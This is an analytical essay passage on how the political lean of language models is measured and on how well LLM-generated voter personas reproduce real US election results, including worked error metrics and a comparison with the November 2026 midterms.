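Most early measurements of lean used questionnaires written for people, especially the Political Compass quiz, which Feng and colleagues gave to their retrained models. The researcher shows the model a statement, such as "Sex outside marriage is usually immoral", and asks for one of four answers, from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The quiz has no neutral option, and the researcher often has to insist before an assistant will agree or disagree.

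A model's answers can depend on how the researcher asks. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon, 2026) reports that three research groups independently found that small changes of wording alter a model's answers. Even changing "do you agree or disagree" to "do you disagree or agree" can have this effect. One of the groups, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, also found in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) that models often took different positions under forced choice than in free text. Base models are even more sensitive to wording. Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026) concluded that a base model's answers vary too much with the wording for a survey to measure its bias.

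Asking each question in many wordings and averaging the answers, as Ceron and colleagues did, removes much of the instability. It doesn't resolve the mismatch between forced and free answers, because the average still describes how a model answers when forced to choose, and chatbot users rarely force it to.

### What models write when nobody asks for an opinion

Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) built *IssueBench* from 1.77 million opening messages that people had sent to chatbots. They extracted 212 political issues and 3,916 templates for writing requests, leaving in the users' spelling mistakes. They gave each issue a neutral, a positive and a negative framing ("capitalism", "capitalism being good", "capitalism being bad") and combined every version with every template to make 2.49 million prompts. They then tested eight models from late 2024 using 1,000 of the templates. Llama 3.1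 70B sorted the responses into five grades from wholly favourable to wholly critical, plus refusals, and almost never labelled praise as criticism.

Under the neutral framing, every model gave the same grade of response at least half the time on more than 70 percent of the issues. GPT-4o-mini did so on 180 of the 212. Its usual response was neutral on 69 of those issues, favourable on 67 and critical on 44. Many of the 44 are issues such as domestic violence and the Holocaust, on which hardly anyone would want balance. But the model also consistently promoted gender-inclusive language and cuts in carbon emissions, which divide American voters.

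To measure partisan lean from these stances, Röttger and colleagues used iSideWith, a website where volunteers vote on political questions. Twenty of its questions matched issues in their set. On each issue, they scored each party's voters by the share in favour minus the share against, and scored the models' texts the same way. The models were closer to Democratic voters on 17 of the 20 issues. Their average distance was about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans, out of a possible 2.

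That is a large difference, though it rests on 20 issues that happened to overlap and on voters who chose to visit a website. The scoring also compares one author with a crowd. A crowd of voters scores near zero when its members disagree, while a single writer with a mild opinion may express it in nearly every text and so score close to 1 or −1. On the death penalty, for example, Democrats were almost evenly split (−0.04), while the models scored about −0.5. The models were more extreme than the voters of either party on ten issues, probably in part because of this scoring.

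The positive and negative framings are more relevant to simulation because they test whether a model can leave its default stance when told to. When asked to, GPT-4o-mini usually wrote favourably on 167 issues and critically on 197. On 77 of the positively framed issues, however, its typical text also mentioned the other side without being asked to. The more often GPT-4o-mini wrote wholly favourable texts about an issue by default, the less often it wrote wholly critical ones on request (a correlation of −0.65 across issues). If personas work similarly, a simulated opponent of carbon cuts will be milder than a simulated supporter.

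A newer test of the same kind found less partisanship. Before Sweden's 2026 election, researchers gave six models 77 writing tasks on each of 107 issues and compared over 148,000 texts with the parties' positions. *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026) reports that the models favoured no party and mostly landed near the middle of Swedish politics. GPT's texts were mostly neutral, while Grok differed from the other models on migration, crime and gender. The models may have become more balanced since 2024. Even if they haven't, the two results are compatible, because a text in the middle of the Swedish spectrum could still be closer to American Democrats than to Republicans.

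### How well a model predicts each party's words

Lerner and Yvon avoid asking the model anything. They feed it texts by different parties and record how well it predicts them, using a measure called perplexity. For a text t of L word fragments, to which the model assigns the probability P(t),

perplexity = 2^(−(1/L) · log₂ P(t))

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely fragments. A lower perplexity means that the model predicted the text better.

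They tested five pairs of models, each a base model and its post-trained version, on party programmes, national parliamentary debates and European Parliament speeches in 37 languages. They matched the parties' texts by length for the programmes and national debates, because models predict longer texts more easily. They then ranked five party families in ten languages, giving 4 points for first place and 0 for last. With the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, social democrats averaged 3.3 points, conservatives 2.4, parties further left 2.1, liberals 1.8 and nationalists 0.4.

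A left-right score would miss this pattern, in which conservatives rank ahead of the left. In the European Parliament, the same model predicted the two big mainstream groups best, with a perplexity of 17.7 for the social democrats and 17.8 for the centre-right. It predicted the Greens (21.0) and members outside any group (21.7) much less accurately. Yet Europe of Freedom and Democracy, a small Eurosceptic group on the right, scored 17.9, so neither size nor closeness to the centre fully explains the order.

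Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, which is different from whether the model's answers agree with it. A party's speeches may be easy to predict because they are full of stock phrases. The test texts may also have been in the models' training data, as Lerner and Yvon acknowledge. They found that perplexities before and after post-training correlate at 0.97 or more across the European groups, and inferred that the differences between groups come from pretraining. That seems right for predictability, but post-training could still change which views a model's answers support without changing which groups' speeches it predicts best.

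The main limitation for simulation is that perplexity was measured without identifying the speaker. In Kang and colleagues' mixture formula, an utterance can be improbable because the model gives such a speaker a low probability, or because it poorly predicts how that speaker talks. A persona fixes only the first problem. To separate the two, a researcher could measure perplexity again with the speaker's party named in the prompt. If the nationalists' disadvantage then disappeared, a persona would probably be enough to simulate them.

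### What companies and governments ask of an assistant

Developers now publish tests of their own. For OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the company wrote about 500 questions. Each of 100 topics has five versions, running from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. A model judge, a version of GPT-5, scored the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1 for five faults:

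- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's view
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side where several are legitimate
- refusing without good reason

The GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than their predecessors. Among the earlier models, o3 had the worst score, 0.138. Charged liberal questions made the answers less balanced than charged conservative ones did.

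Anthropic tests for political bias with pairs of requests, such as one for an argument in favour of Democratic healthcare policy and one for the Republican equivalent. A judge model checks whether the two responses are equally deep and helpful. The version in Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, Grok 4 96, Claude Opus 4.1 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 66. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge. Its judgements matched GPT-5's on 92 percent of individual pairs, and the two differed most over Llama 4, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*.

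Newer models score higher. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5. In October, Anthropic reported even-handedness scores of 99 percent for all three of its 5.5 models, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an editorial on the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot. The site could not find how many prompt pairs were used, who or what judged them, or the margin of error. When models score 99 percent, a test has almost no room left to tell good ones apart.

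These tests don't measure how users see the answers. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research by Andrew Hall and two co-authors in which users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. Applying Stray's definition of neutrality, which depends on approval from both sides, would also require asking people.

A high score on a paired test is mildly encouraging for someone simulating a debate, since the model can at least argue for either party with similar effort. Several of the other criteria are less suited to simulation because they reward a model for behaving like a balanced assistant. Anthropic, for example, measures how often a model acknowledges opposing views, which Opus 4.1 did 46 percent of the time. OpenAI does not penalize a one-sided answer when the user has asked for one. How much training for such scores harms a model's ability to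 play a role depends on whether the model learns the same exception.

The companies also tested their models in conditions that differ from a simulation. Anthropic ran Claude with the standing instructions from its consumer app, which ask for balance. Researchers who send thousands of personas through the programming interface usually write their own instructions, and Anthropic doesn't require them to follow its standards of even-handedness. Users also rarely ask the kind of voting question usually put to a silicon sample. Anthropic estimates in *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) that people ask whom or what to vote for in about 0.01 percent of American conversations with Claude.

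The US government also requires neutrality from the language models that federal agencies buy. The requirement comes from an executive order of July 2025, and the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) sets out how agencies must apply it. New contracts must require models to be truthful on factual questions and to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and in May the Department of Energy (2026) reminded its staff by letter that they must enforce both principles. The guidance isn't binding for national security systems, and it expires in December 2027 unless the budget office's director decides otherwise.

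The guidance sets no passing score. Agencies must collect basic documents from the vendor, and they may ask for the results of bias tests, such as those using prompt pairs on political topics. The ban on partisan judgments covers those that developers encode "intentionally", so a lean that a model absorbed from web text may fall outside it. The ban also exempts judgments that the user prompts, so a federal researcher who tells a model to answer as a Republican retiree seems to be within the rules. But the rules don't require the simulated retiree to vote as real ones do, so a compliant model may still be a poor simulator.

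### How far a simulated vote misses

For that, the researcher needs measures of error. Yu and colleagues start with the Republican share of the simulated two-party vote in each state s:

P(s) = R / (R + D)

R and D are the numbers of personas voting Republican and Democratic. Personas with no preference are not counted, which can cause a skew. If a model's Republican personas decline to choose more often than its Democratic ones, the Republican share falls even if no persona switches parties.

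Let A(s) be the actual Republican share and E(s) the state's electoral votes, which serve as its weight. The weighted absolute error averages the size of the misses:

WAE = Σ E(s) · |P(s) − A(s)| / Σ E(s)

The bias metric is the same average with the signs left in:

BM = Σ E(s) · (P(s) − A(s)) / Σ E(s)

A negative bias metric means the simulation came out too Democratic, and a positive one too Republican. Suppose a simulation covers three states:

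| State | Weight | Error, in points | Weight × error | Weight × size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | −8 | −80 | 80 |
| Second | 20 | −5 | −100 | 100 |
| Third | 10 | +4 | +40 | 40 |
| Total | 40 | | −140 | 220 |

The absolute error is 220/40, or 5.5 points, and the bias is −140/40, or −3.5 points. They differ in size because the error in the third state was in the opposite direction and cancelled part of the bias.

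If T stands for the weighted misses towards the Republicans and U for those towards the Democrats, both counted as positive, then WAE = T + U and BM = T − U. In the example, T is 1 and U is 4.5. The two metrics can be equal in size only if T or U is zero, meaning that every miss was in the same direction. When GPT-4o simulated the 2024 election from demographic personas alone, Yu and colleagues measured an absolute error of 21.35 and a bias of −21.35, so no state erred towards the Republicans.

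A simulation can have a bias near zero and still be inaccurate. A more elaborate simulation of the 2020 election had a published absolute error of 5.24 and a bias of +0.34. These figures imply about 2.8 points of Republican error and 2.5 of Democratic error, which nearly cancel in the bias.

Yu and colleagues also report a weighted mean squared error, which gives more weight to large errors. In the example it is (640 + 500 + 160)/40, or 32.5 squared points. Its square root, 5.7 points, is easier to compare with the other two. They used at least 4,269 personas per state, enough to keep the random sampling error to about 1.5 points, so sampling alone can't explain an error of 20 points.

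### Errors that a correct total can hide

Errors can also cancel between groups within a state. If men and women cast equal numbers of votes, and 52 percent of men and 46 percent of women vote Republican, the Republican share is 49 percent. A simulation in which 70 percent of men and 28 percent of women vote Republican also gives 49 percent, even though it is 18 points too high for men and 18 points too low for women. Researchers can catch this by calculating the signed error separately for every group they draw conclusions about. Yu and colleagues found a similar case in their simulation of the 2020 election, where a Republican lead of 2 points among real male voters became 47.6 points among the male personas.

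On questions with more than two answers, the average can be right while the spread is wrong. Take a five-point scale from strong opposition (1) to strong support (5):

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers (%) | 30 | 15 | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| Simulated answers (%) | 5 | 20 | 50 | 20 | 5 |

The real and simulated answers both average exactly 3, but the real public is polarised, while the simulated public is moderate. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 1.64 for the real answers and 0.89 for the simulated ones. This narrowing is called variance compression.

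The Wasserstein distance picks up errors in both the average and the spread. It is the least total movement needed to turn one set of answers into the other, where moving the whole population by one step counts as 1. To calculate it, add up the answers from the left, so that F(k) is the share of real answers at or below point k and G(k) is the simulated share. Then

W = Σ |F(k) − G(k)|

with k running from 1 to 4. Here the differences are 0.25, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.25, so W is 0.90, and the average simulated respondent would have to move nine-tenths of a step.

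Like the absolute error, the Wasserstein distance has no sign. In a two-party vote, it equals the absolute error in one party's share. On a longer scale, it is never smaller than the gap between the two averages, and it equals that gap only when the two distributions can be matched by moving answers in one direction. A large distance with equal averages, as here, therefore points to a problem of spread rather than lean.

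None of these measures shows why a simulation went wrong. One way to look for a partisan cause is to swap the party labels. The researcher asks a persona to choose between two platforms, one labelled Democratic and the other Republican, then swaps the labels and asks the same persona again, keeping the platforms, their order and the rest of the wording the same. If 70 percent of personas choose a platform under one label and 40 percent choose it under the other, switching the label changes the platform's support by 30 percentage points.

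Real voters follow party labels too, so a 30-point label effect is not necessarily a fault. It would be more suspicious if the Democratic label raised support among Democratic personas far more than the Republican label did among otherwise identical Republican ones. Even that is a skew only if real Democrats and Republicans differ less in how they respond to their own party's label. With invented parties, the test has a clear right answer, because swapping the names "Party A" and "Party B" should change nothing. Any change is a flaw in the simulator.

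### Does a model's lean predict the skew?

If a model's lean reliably predicted a simulation's skew, a researcher could test the model once with a questionnaire and know how to correct every simulation that used it. The evidence is indirect and mostly against this. GPT-4o's bias in the 2024 simulations shrank from −21.35 to −2.95 points when Yu and colleagues added information about the candidates and had the model infer each persona's ideology before voting. GPT-4o has one default stance, however it is measured, so that stance can't explain the change.

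Different models with similar leans also produce different skews. Röttger and colleagues measured almost identical stances across developers, apart from a few issues such as Chinese politics. But when Yu and colleagues ran the same elaborate simulation on models from two of those developers, the bias was −5.44 points for Llama 3.1 70B and −9.47 for a Qwen model of similar size. Both results were skewed towards the Democrats, as the models' default stances would suggest, so a model's lean may help predict the direction of a skew even where it is a poor predictor of the size.

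Some results support a link between a model's lean and a simulation's skew. GPT-4o-mini had trouble arguing against its default stance, and a model has to do much the same when it plays a persona who disagrees with it. Lerner and Yvon found that models translate a party's speeches less well when they predict that party's words poorly. In that study, a measurement of the model alone predicted uneven performance, but in translation rather than voting.

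A direct test would measure the lean of many models in several ways, run them all on the same personas and the same election, and correlate the measured leans with the simulated votes. It should also vary how much information the personas contain. Until such a test shows a stable relationship, using a model's questionnaire score to correct a simulated vote is risky. With the simple prompt, GPT-4o played respondents to a 2016 survey and gave the Republicans 63 percent of the vote, compared with 48 percent among the real respondents. Correcting for the usual left lean would have raised the Republican share further and increased the error.

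## Simulated American voters and where their votes go wrong

GPT-4o's Republican error on the 2016 survey is unusual. In most of Yu and colleagues' simulations, the personas' vote was too Democratic, sometimes by more than 20 points. The researchers used three versions of the prompt, each adding one element to the previous one, so the results show which additions changed the vote.

### Three versions of the prompt

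In the simplest version, the model receives a persona's demographic facts, the year and the candidates' names, but nothing about what the candidates stand for, and then votes. The next version adds the parties' policy agendas and the candidates' biographies from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics. Because a slanted summary of this material would skew every vote, Yu and colleagues compared summaries by GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B and used Llama's, which they found more balanced.

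The final version splits the decision into two steps. The model first reads the persona and the parties' agendas and places the persona on a scale from "very liberal" to "very conservative". The researchers then add that label to the persona and ask for the vote, keeping the campaign information in the prompt. They took the idea from political science. Over several decades, American liberals have sorted themselves into the Democratic Party and conservatives into the Republican Party, so ideology now predicts votes well.

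The table shows the bias metric in percentage points, where a negative number means too Democratic:

| Election and model | Demographics only | With campaign information | With inferred ideology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, GPT-4o | −22.8 | −15.0 | +0.3 |
| 2024, GPT-4o | −21.4 | −26.0 | −3.0 |
| 2024, Llama 3.1 70B | −20.0 | −10.2 | −5.4 |
| 2024, Qwen 72B | not run | not run | −9.5 |
| 2024, DeepSeek-V3 | not run | not run | −14.6 |

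The 2020 figures cover 21 states and the 2024 figures cover 11 competitive ones. An error of −21.4 means that in a state that really split evenly, more than 71 percent of the personas would vote Democratic.

Campaign information halved Llama's error in 2024 but increased GPT-4o's, although both models received the same summaries. It had reduced GPT-4o's error in 2020, so telling the personas about the candidates is not a reliable correction. The ideology step helped in all three cases where Yu and colleagues could compare it with the simpler prompts, but the remaining skew depends heavily on the model. DeepSeek-V3 with the full design did worse than Llama without the ideology step.

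The 2024 results are the harder test, because the models' training text ended before the election. That text almost certainly included the 2020 results, but this helped the simplest prompt surprisingly little. It still skewed the 2020 vote towards the Democrats, even in Alabama and South Carolina. The prompt has the model predict how one person would vote, and nothing in it makes thousands of separate predictions add up to the total in the training text.

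The bias of −3.0 also understates the errors in some states. In the full design, GPT-4o gave Donald Trump 34.8 percent of the two-party vote in Nevada, 44.4 in Georgia, 47.9 in Pennsylvania and 48.9 in Michigan, all of which he won. It gave him 54.9 percent in Wisconsin, which he won by less than a point. The weighted average was small largely because the simulation was within about three points of the actual result in Texas and Florida, which have the most electoral votes of the 11 states.

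### The same model on two surveys

Yu and colleagues also built personas from real respondents to the American National Election Studies, the survey that Argyle and colleagues had used with GPT-3. GPT-4o's Republican share of the two-party vote, in percent, was as follows:

| | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Real respondents | 47.7 | 41.2 |
| Demographics only | 63.3 | 30.1 |
| With campaign information | 66.4 | 10.0 |
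| With ideology | 46.8 | 46.8 |

With the two simpler prompts, the personas' votes were 16 and 19 points too Republican in 2016 and, by the paper's formula, 11 and 31 points too Democratic in 2020. The paper's main text describes the 2020 results as underestimates of Democratic support, but this looks like a mistake, because the formula gives the figures as Republican shares.

A model with one default stance thus missed by 19 points in one direction and 31 in the other, and nobody has tested why. Election results in GPT-4o's training data may have influenced its answers. Trump won in 2016 and lost in 2020, and in both years the error in the winner's favour grew when the prompt contained more about the campaign. Differences between the personas may also explain the errors. The 2016 data recorded how respondents felt about the American flag and which state they lived in, and the 2020 data lacked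 both. The model may treat a persona with warm feelings about the flag as Republican regardless of its other details. Rerunning the 2016 personas without the flag question would be an easy way to check this.

For the 2020 ideology row, Yu and colleagues used respondents' self-reported ideology because the data lacked some of the variables needed to infer it. The result was still 5.6 points too Republican. For 2016 they tried both kinds of label, and those GPT-4o inferred gave a slightly more accurate total than the self-reported ones. They take this as a sign that the model can produce meaningful ideological labels, but an error in the inferred labels is probably cancelling an error in the simulated votes.

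### Votes that follow ideology too closely

Yu and colleagues used logistic regression to test how well ideology predicts the vote. Among real respondents, each step toward the conservative end of a seven-point ideology scale multiplied the odds of a Republican vote by about 4.6 (a coefficient of 1.53). Among GPT-4o's personas, each step multiplied the odds by about 140 in 2024 (4.95) and about 2,300 in 2020 (7.76).

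The regression also gives a pseudo R-squared, a measure of fit that is 0 when ideology doesn't help predict the vote and approaches 1 when it predicts every vote. It was 0.44 for people, 0.75 for the 2024 personas and 0.91 for the 2020 personas. With Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, ideology separated the two parties' voters so completely that the regression failed.

Some of this follows from the design, because the model writes the label and then reads it immediately before voting, whereas a survey respondent reports an ideology among many other answers. But if nearly every conservative persona votes Republican and nearly every liberal one votes Democratic, the result depends mostly on how many personas get each label. Accurate totals therefore don't prove that the skew has gone, since it may have moved from the voting step to the labelling step. DeepSeek-V3's error of −14.6 could come from too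 many liberal labels. Comparing the labels with the ideology that people in those states report would show whether there are too many.

A simulated electorate of this kind has hardly any conservatives who vote Democratic or liberals who vote Republican. It would be a poor way to test a message aimed at such voters, even in a year when it got the overall vote right.

### Do simulations exaggerate groups or flatten them?

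The 2020 personas also exaggerated the differences between demographic groups. Male personas favored the Republican by 47.6 points, compared with 2 points among real men. Since the overall result was nearly right, the female personas must have been far too Democratic. Yu and colleagues found similar exaggeration by race, age and education.

One likely cause is that a model tends to give the most probable answer instead of sampling from the possible ones. Suppose 55 percent of the people who fit a description vote Republican. A faithful simulator would have 55 of every 100 such personas vote Republican, but a model that always gives the most likely answer would have all 100 do so. This exaggerates small differences between groups. Yu and colleagues didn't test whether GPT-4o does this, so the explanation is a conjecture.

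More recent studies disagree about whether exaggeration is typical. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a Pew Research Center report, Chapekis, Lau and colleagues (2026) found that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers nearly universal. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) found instead that the model pulled every group toward an even split. Its simulated answers missed by 13.8 points among Democrats, 11.7 among Republicans and 10.4 among independents, compared with 6.6 for the whole sample. The second study comes from Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so benefits when synthetic ones do badly. Its results shouldn't be dismissed for that reason, but independent confirmation would be useful.

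The form of the question may explain part of the disagreement. Yu and colleagues made each persona choose one option. In its test on the 2026 midterms, Verasight asked the model for the probability of each vote, and the differences between groups came out too small. A single choice hides the model's uncertainty, which a probability can show. Running the same personas through the same model in both formats would test this explanation. Until someone does, researchers can't assume that the gap between, say, young and old voters in a silicon sample is larger or smaller than the real one.

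### Accurate averages with too little variety

Simulated voters differ too little within groups as well as too much between them. Both errors occur if all the personas that share a description give the same answer. Bisbee and colleagues (2024) documented the lack of variety within groups by having ChatGPT answer as respondents to the American National Election Studies. Its average ratings of political and social groups were often close to the real ones, but its answers varied far less than people's, as Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* recounts.

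This variance compression makes a simulation look more precise than it is. The usual margin of error is proportional to the spread of the answers and shrinks with the square root of the sample size. If the simulated spread is half the real one, 1,000 simulated answers will appear as precise as 4,000 real ones, and a real survey sized using the simulated spread would be much too small.

Bisbee and colleagues also ran the same regressions on the simulated and the real answers, and the coefficients often differed. This matters more to most political scientists than an error in the average, because they usually want to know how age or religion relates to an opinion when other things are equal. A sample can have the right average and still misrepresent that relationship. The result also qualifies Argyle and colleagues' encouraging finding that associations between survey answers in their silicon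 sample were close to the human ones. An association between two answers can match the human data even when the coefficient is wrong in a regression that includes several other answers.

The same prompt also gave different answers over three months, presumably because OpenAI had changed the model behind ChatGPT. Nobody can repeat a simulated vote unless the researcher reports which version of the model produced it.

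### Richer personas drift further from the real vote

A natural response to stereotyped personas is to make them more detailed. Census tables say how many 40-year-old Hispanic men live in Florida, but not what they do at weekends or how they feel about their neighbours, so many developers have a language model fill in the rest. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, measured what this does to a simulated election. They made personas in four grades:

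- age, sex, race and state, drawn from census data with no model involved
- the same facts plus items such as education and occupation, which a model picks from fixed lists
- further items such as party affiliation and leisure interests, which a model writes freely
- a free description of the person, written by a model from the census facts

Researchers used six open models to generate about a million personas and had them vote in simulations of the 2016, 2020 and 2024 presidential elections. Personas based only on census data came closest to the real results. The vote moved further left with each increase in model-written content, and when Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the descriptions and cast the votes, the Democrat won every state in 2024. The shift also appeared in 2016 and 2020, even though the models' training data covered those elections, and it appeared when one model wrote the personas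 and another voted. One model, Yi-34B, leaned the other way, and its results in a simulation of 2020 were clearly too Republican.

In Argyle and colleagues' formula, P(B) is the mix of people being simulated. When a model fills in the personas' party affiliations and beliefs, it again determines that mix, even if the ages and races match the census exactly.

Li and colleagues also found that the descriptions became more positive and more subjective as the model wrote more, with frequent words such as "love", "proud" and "community" and little about hardship. They suggest that this cheerfulness produces the progressive votes. It may, but they show only that the two increase together. They didn't rerun the election with the personas rewritten in a gloomier tone, and where a persona includes a party affiliation, the model's choice of that affiliation is a simpler explanation. The drift also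 appeared on questions about consumer choices and culture, where personas with more model-written detail were more likely to choose an expensive environmentally friendly car over a cheap ordinary one and *La La Land* over *Transformers*. There were no human answers to those questions for comparison, so the results don't establish that this shift is an error.

Adding real data to personas, rather than details invented by a model, has mixed effects. *FlockVote* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) simulated the 2024 election in seven swing states with a Qwen model released that April. Without campaign information, adding religion to the personas from a census of American congregations raised the Republican share by between 1.1 and 2.4 points in each of six states. This reduced a large Democratic skew, but the Republican share was still nearly 7 points or more below the polls in five of the six.

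They also report that adding education improved accuracy, because a simulation of the 2020 election then produced the right winner in Wisconsin. But by their own figures, adding education made the results less accurate in California, Georgia and Michigan, where the simulated Republican share was already too low and fell by a further 0.9, 3.4 and 0.9 points, respectively.

The finished simulation, which also gave the personas the candidates' positions on the economy, immigration and abortion, had Trump winning six of the seven states and losing Nevada by 0.17 points. In the actual election, he won all seven. The campaign information probably accounts for most of the simulated result, since without it the same model had Kamala Harris ahead by 8 points in Pennsylvania and 16 in Georgia. When Yu and colleagues used GPT-4o, campaign information pushed the 2024 vote in the opposite direction. The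 FlockVote result is also weaker as a forecast than it appears. The model hadn't seen the outcome, but Zhou and colleagues knew how close the race was because they had compared versions of the persona with polls from September 2024.

Even real information about a person's politics doesn't guarantee more accurate simulated totals. Morris, Leff and Enns (2025), in *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, built personas from 1,500 respondents to a Verasight survey, including their party and ideology. They then tried adding whether each person had voted in 2024, their view of Trump's tariffs, and an instruction to reason step by step, as well as using a newer model, GPT-5. A different combination worked best for each of three questions. The best one for voting intentions in the 2026 House elections came within a point of the survey, but it was the least accurate for Trump's approval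 rating. On immigration, GPT-5 with all the added information missed by 11.3 points. Adding people's views of tariffs made individual answers more accurate but didn't fix the totals, possibly because the model assigned undecided respondents to the wrong side.

A researcher who tunes a prompt until it reproduces the last election may therefore be making it worse at everything else.

### Voters that return a probability

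Generating a written answer for every persona is slow, so some researchers now use decision models, which return a probability for each option on a fixed list and write no text. In *General Decision Models*, Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) built one called SII-Decision-27B by training a Qwen model to give immediately the answer it would reach after long reasoning. They put an early version into ElectionSim, an existing simulation of the 2024 election with voters based on real social-media users.

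The simulation used a sample of about 330,000 voters, each described by state, five demographic attributes and recent posts. For each voter, the model gave the probability of a vote for Harris twice, once with each candidate listed first, so that a preference for the first option would cancel out. A state's Democratic share was the average of these probabilities.

The simulation correctly predicted the winner in 47 of 51 contests (the 50 states and Washington, D.C.), one more than ElectionSim's original voters, which GPT-4o-mini had played. Repeating the 2020 results would have got 45 right, since only six states changed hands between 2020 and 2024. The new voters' errors in vote share were about twice as large as the original simulation's. A prediction can have a large error in vote share and still get the winner right, as when a state voted 40 percent Democratic and the simulation gives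 25.

In all four states it got wrong, the simulation predicted a Harris win but Trump won. Every version that Duan and colleagues ran, including two with the commercial decision model Jev, overestimated Harris's share, by two to six points on average. The Qwen model underneath SII-Decision-27B came out in 2026, so its training data very probably included the 2024 results. The skew remained anyway, as it did with GPT-4o and the 2020 election.

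The size of the Democratic error in ElectionSim itself is less certain. Yu and colleagues found a bias of +1.3, slightly too Republican, in a published ElectionSim forecast for their 11 competitive states. Duan and colleagues found the archived output of the original simulation too Democratic. The two analyses covered different states and may have used different runs.

In a run that used only demographic information, liberal Republicans defected to Harris about twice as often as conservative Democrats defected to Trump. Duan and colleagues treat this as a sign of the model's lean. It could be, but real liberal Republicans may also defect more often than real conservative Democrats, and the comparison includes no data on real voters.

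In a separate experiment in the same study, Duan and colleagues gave Jev simple problems with four possible outcomes whose true probabilities they could calculate. When Jev had only the starting proportions to go on, it always picked the most likely outcome, but it gave that outcome an average probability of 89 percent when the true average was 36 percent. A voter model with this fault would exaggerate a group's mild tendencies into near-certainties, so asking for probabilities can't fully fix the problem. SII-Decision-27B was better calibrated than Jev on general questions, but it is unclear whether it has the same fault with voters.

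### The midterms of November 2026

The elections discussed so far had all taken place before the studies were published, so a model could have memorized the result, or a designer could have adjusted the simulation until it fit. The congressional elections of November 2026 allowed an out-of-sample test, and at least two groups produced estimates that we can now compare with the count.

The Democrats won the House vote by 56 percent to 42, according to Montanaro and Conley's *The midterms were the largest win for either party in 50 years* (2026). By December 2, with more votes counted, their lead was 14.2 points (Political Wire, *Democrats’ National Lead Keeps Growing*, 2026). They won at least 258 House seats (PBS News, *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats*, 2026) and took the Senate by 56 seats to 44. Pollsters had expected a Democratic win, but not one this large.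 Rothschild called it a major polling miss in *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016* (2026).

Verasight tested GPT-6 on 14 competitive Senate races. For each state, Verasight drew 1,000 personas from a detailed population table that it had adjusted to match the 2024 election result and current national figures for party identification. GPT-6 then gave the probability that each persona would vote for each party. Verasight froze the forecast five weeks before election day and later scored both the forecast and the polling averages from that date against the returns available on November 5.

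The simulated margins between the two parties had a root-mean-square error of 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for the polls. Both were too Republican on average, the simulation by 5.7 points and the polls by 3.8. The simulation predicted 9 of the 14 winners correctly, and the polls predicted 10.

The squared root-mean-square error equals the squared average error, which is the part all the races shared, plus the variance of the errors around that average. Removing the shared part gives a rough estimate of the error that varied between races: √(8.3² − 5.7²), or 6.0 points, for the simulation and √(6.4² − 3.8²), or 5.1, for the polls. The simulation was therefore somewhat worse than the polls at predicting differences between states, and its national error was also larger. Polls of real people shared most of that national error, 3.8 of the 5.7 points. Voters may have moved towards the Democrats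 in the last five weeks, or both methods may have misjudged who would turn out.

Verasight has the same commercial interest here as in its earlier studies, and it set up both the simulation and the comparison. But it finalized the forecast in advance, and the polls don't look very good in its report either. Better polls were available by the end of the campaign. *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026) compared five pollsters' final surveys in six toss-up Senate races. The average miss ranged from 2.1 points for the *New York Times* and Siena to 7.2 for Emerson, and every individual miss of more than 5 points underestimated the Democrats.

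In the other test, an academic group simulated one weekly poll on the House elections (Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues, 2026, *Polling Without People*). They modelled their personas on research into how people answer survey questions, which involves recalling relevant facts and forming a judgement before choosing an answer. Each persona had an invented biography and memories of important events, and some also read news before deciding whether and how to vote. After the results were adjusted statistically to match the make-up of the population, the Democratic lead was 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average at the time.

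Jonaitis and colleagues treat the gap as a sign of persistent leftward bias. The count changes that reading. The table shows how far each estimate of the Democratic lead was from the result:

| Estimate | Error in the Democratic lead, in points |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 personas, average of 14 Senate races | 5.7 too low |
| Polls from the same date, same races | 3.8 too low |
| Jonaitis and colleagues' personas, national House vote | 4.5 too high |
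| Polling average, national House vote | 5.5 too low |

More than half of the 10-point gap between the House simulation and the polls came from error in the polls. The simulation was still too Democratic, but it was a point closer to the result than the polling average.

I would be wrong to call that a victory for simulation, and a careful reader should resist it too.

One national figure from one week, with wide uncertainty around it, can't show whether the simulator was skilled or lucky. A simulator with a constant Democratic skew will look good when the polls understate the Democrats and bad when they overstate them. The comparison does show the danger of treating polls as the truth. Correcting the simulation to match the polling average would have moved it from 4.5 points too high to 5.5 points too low.

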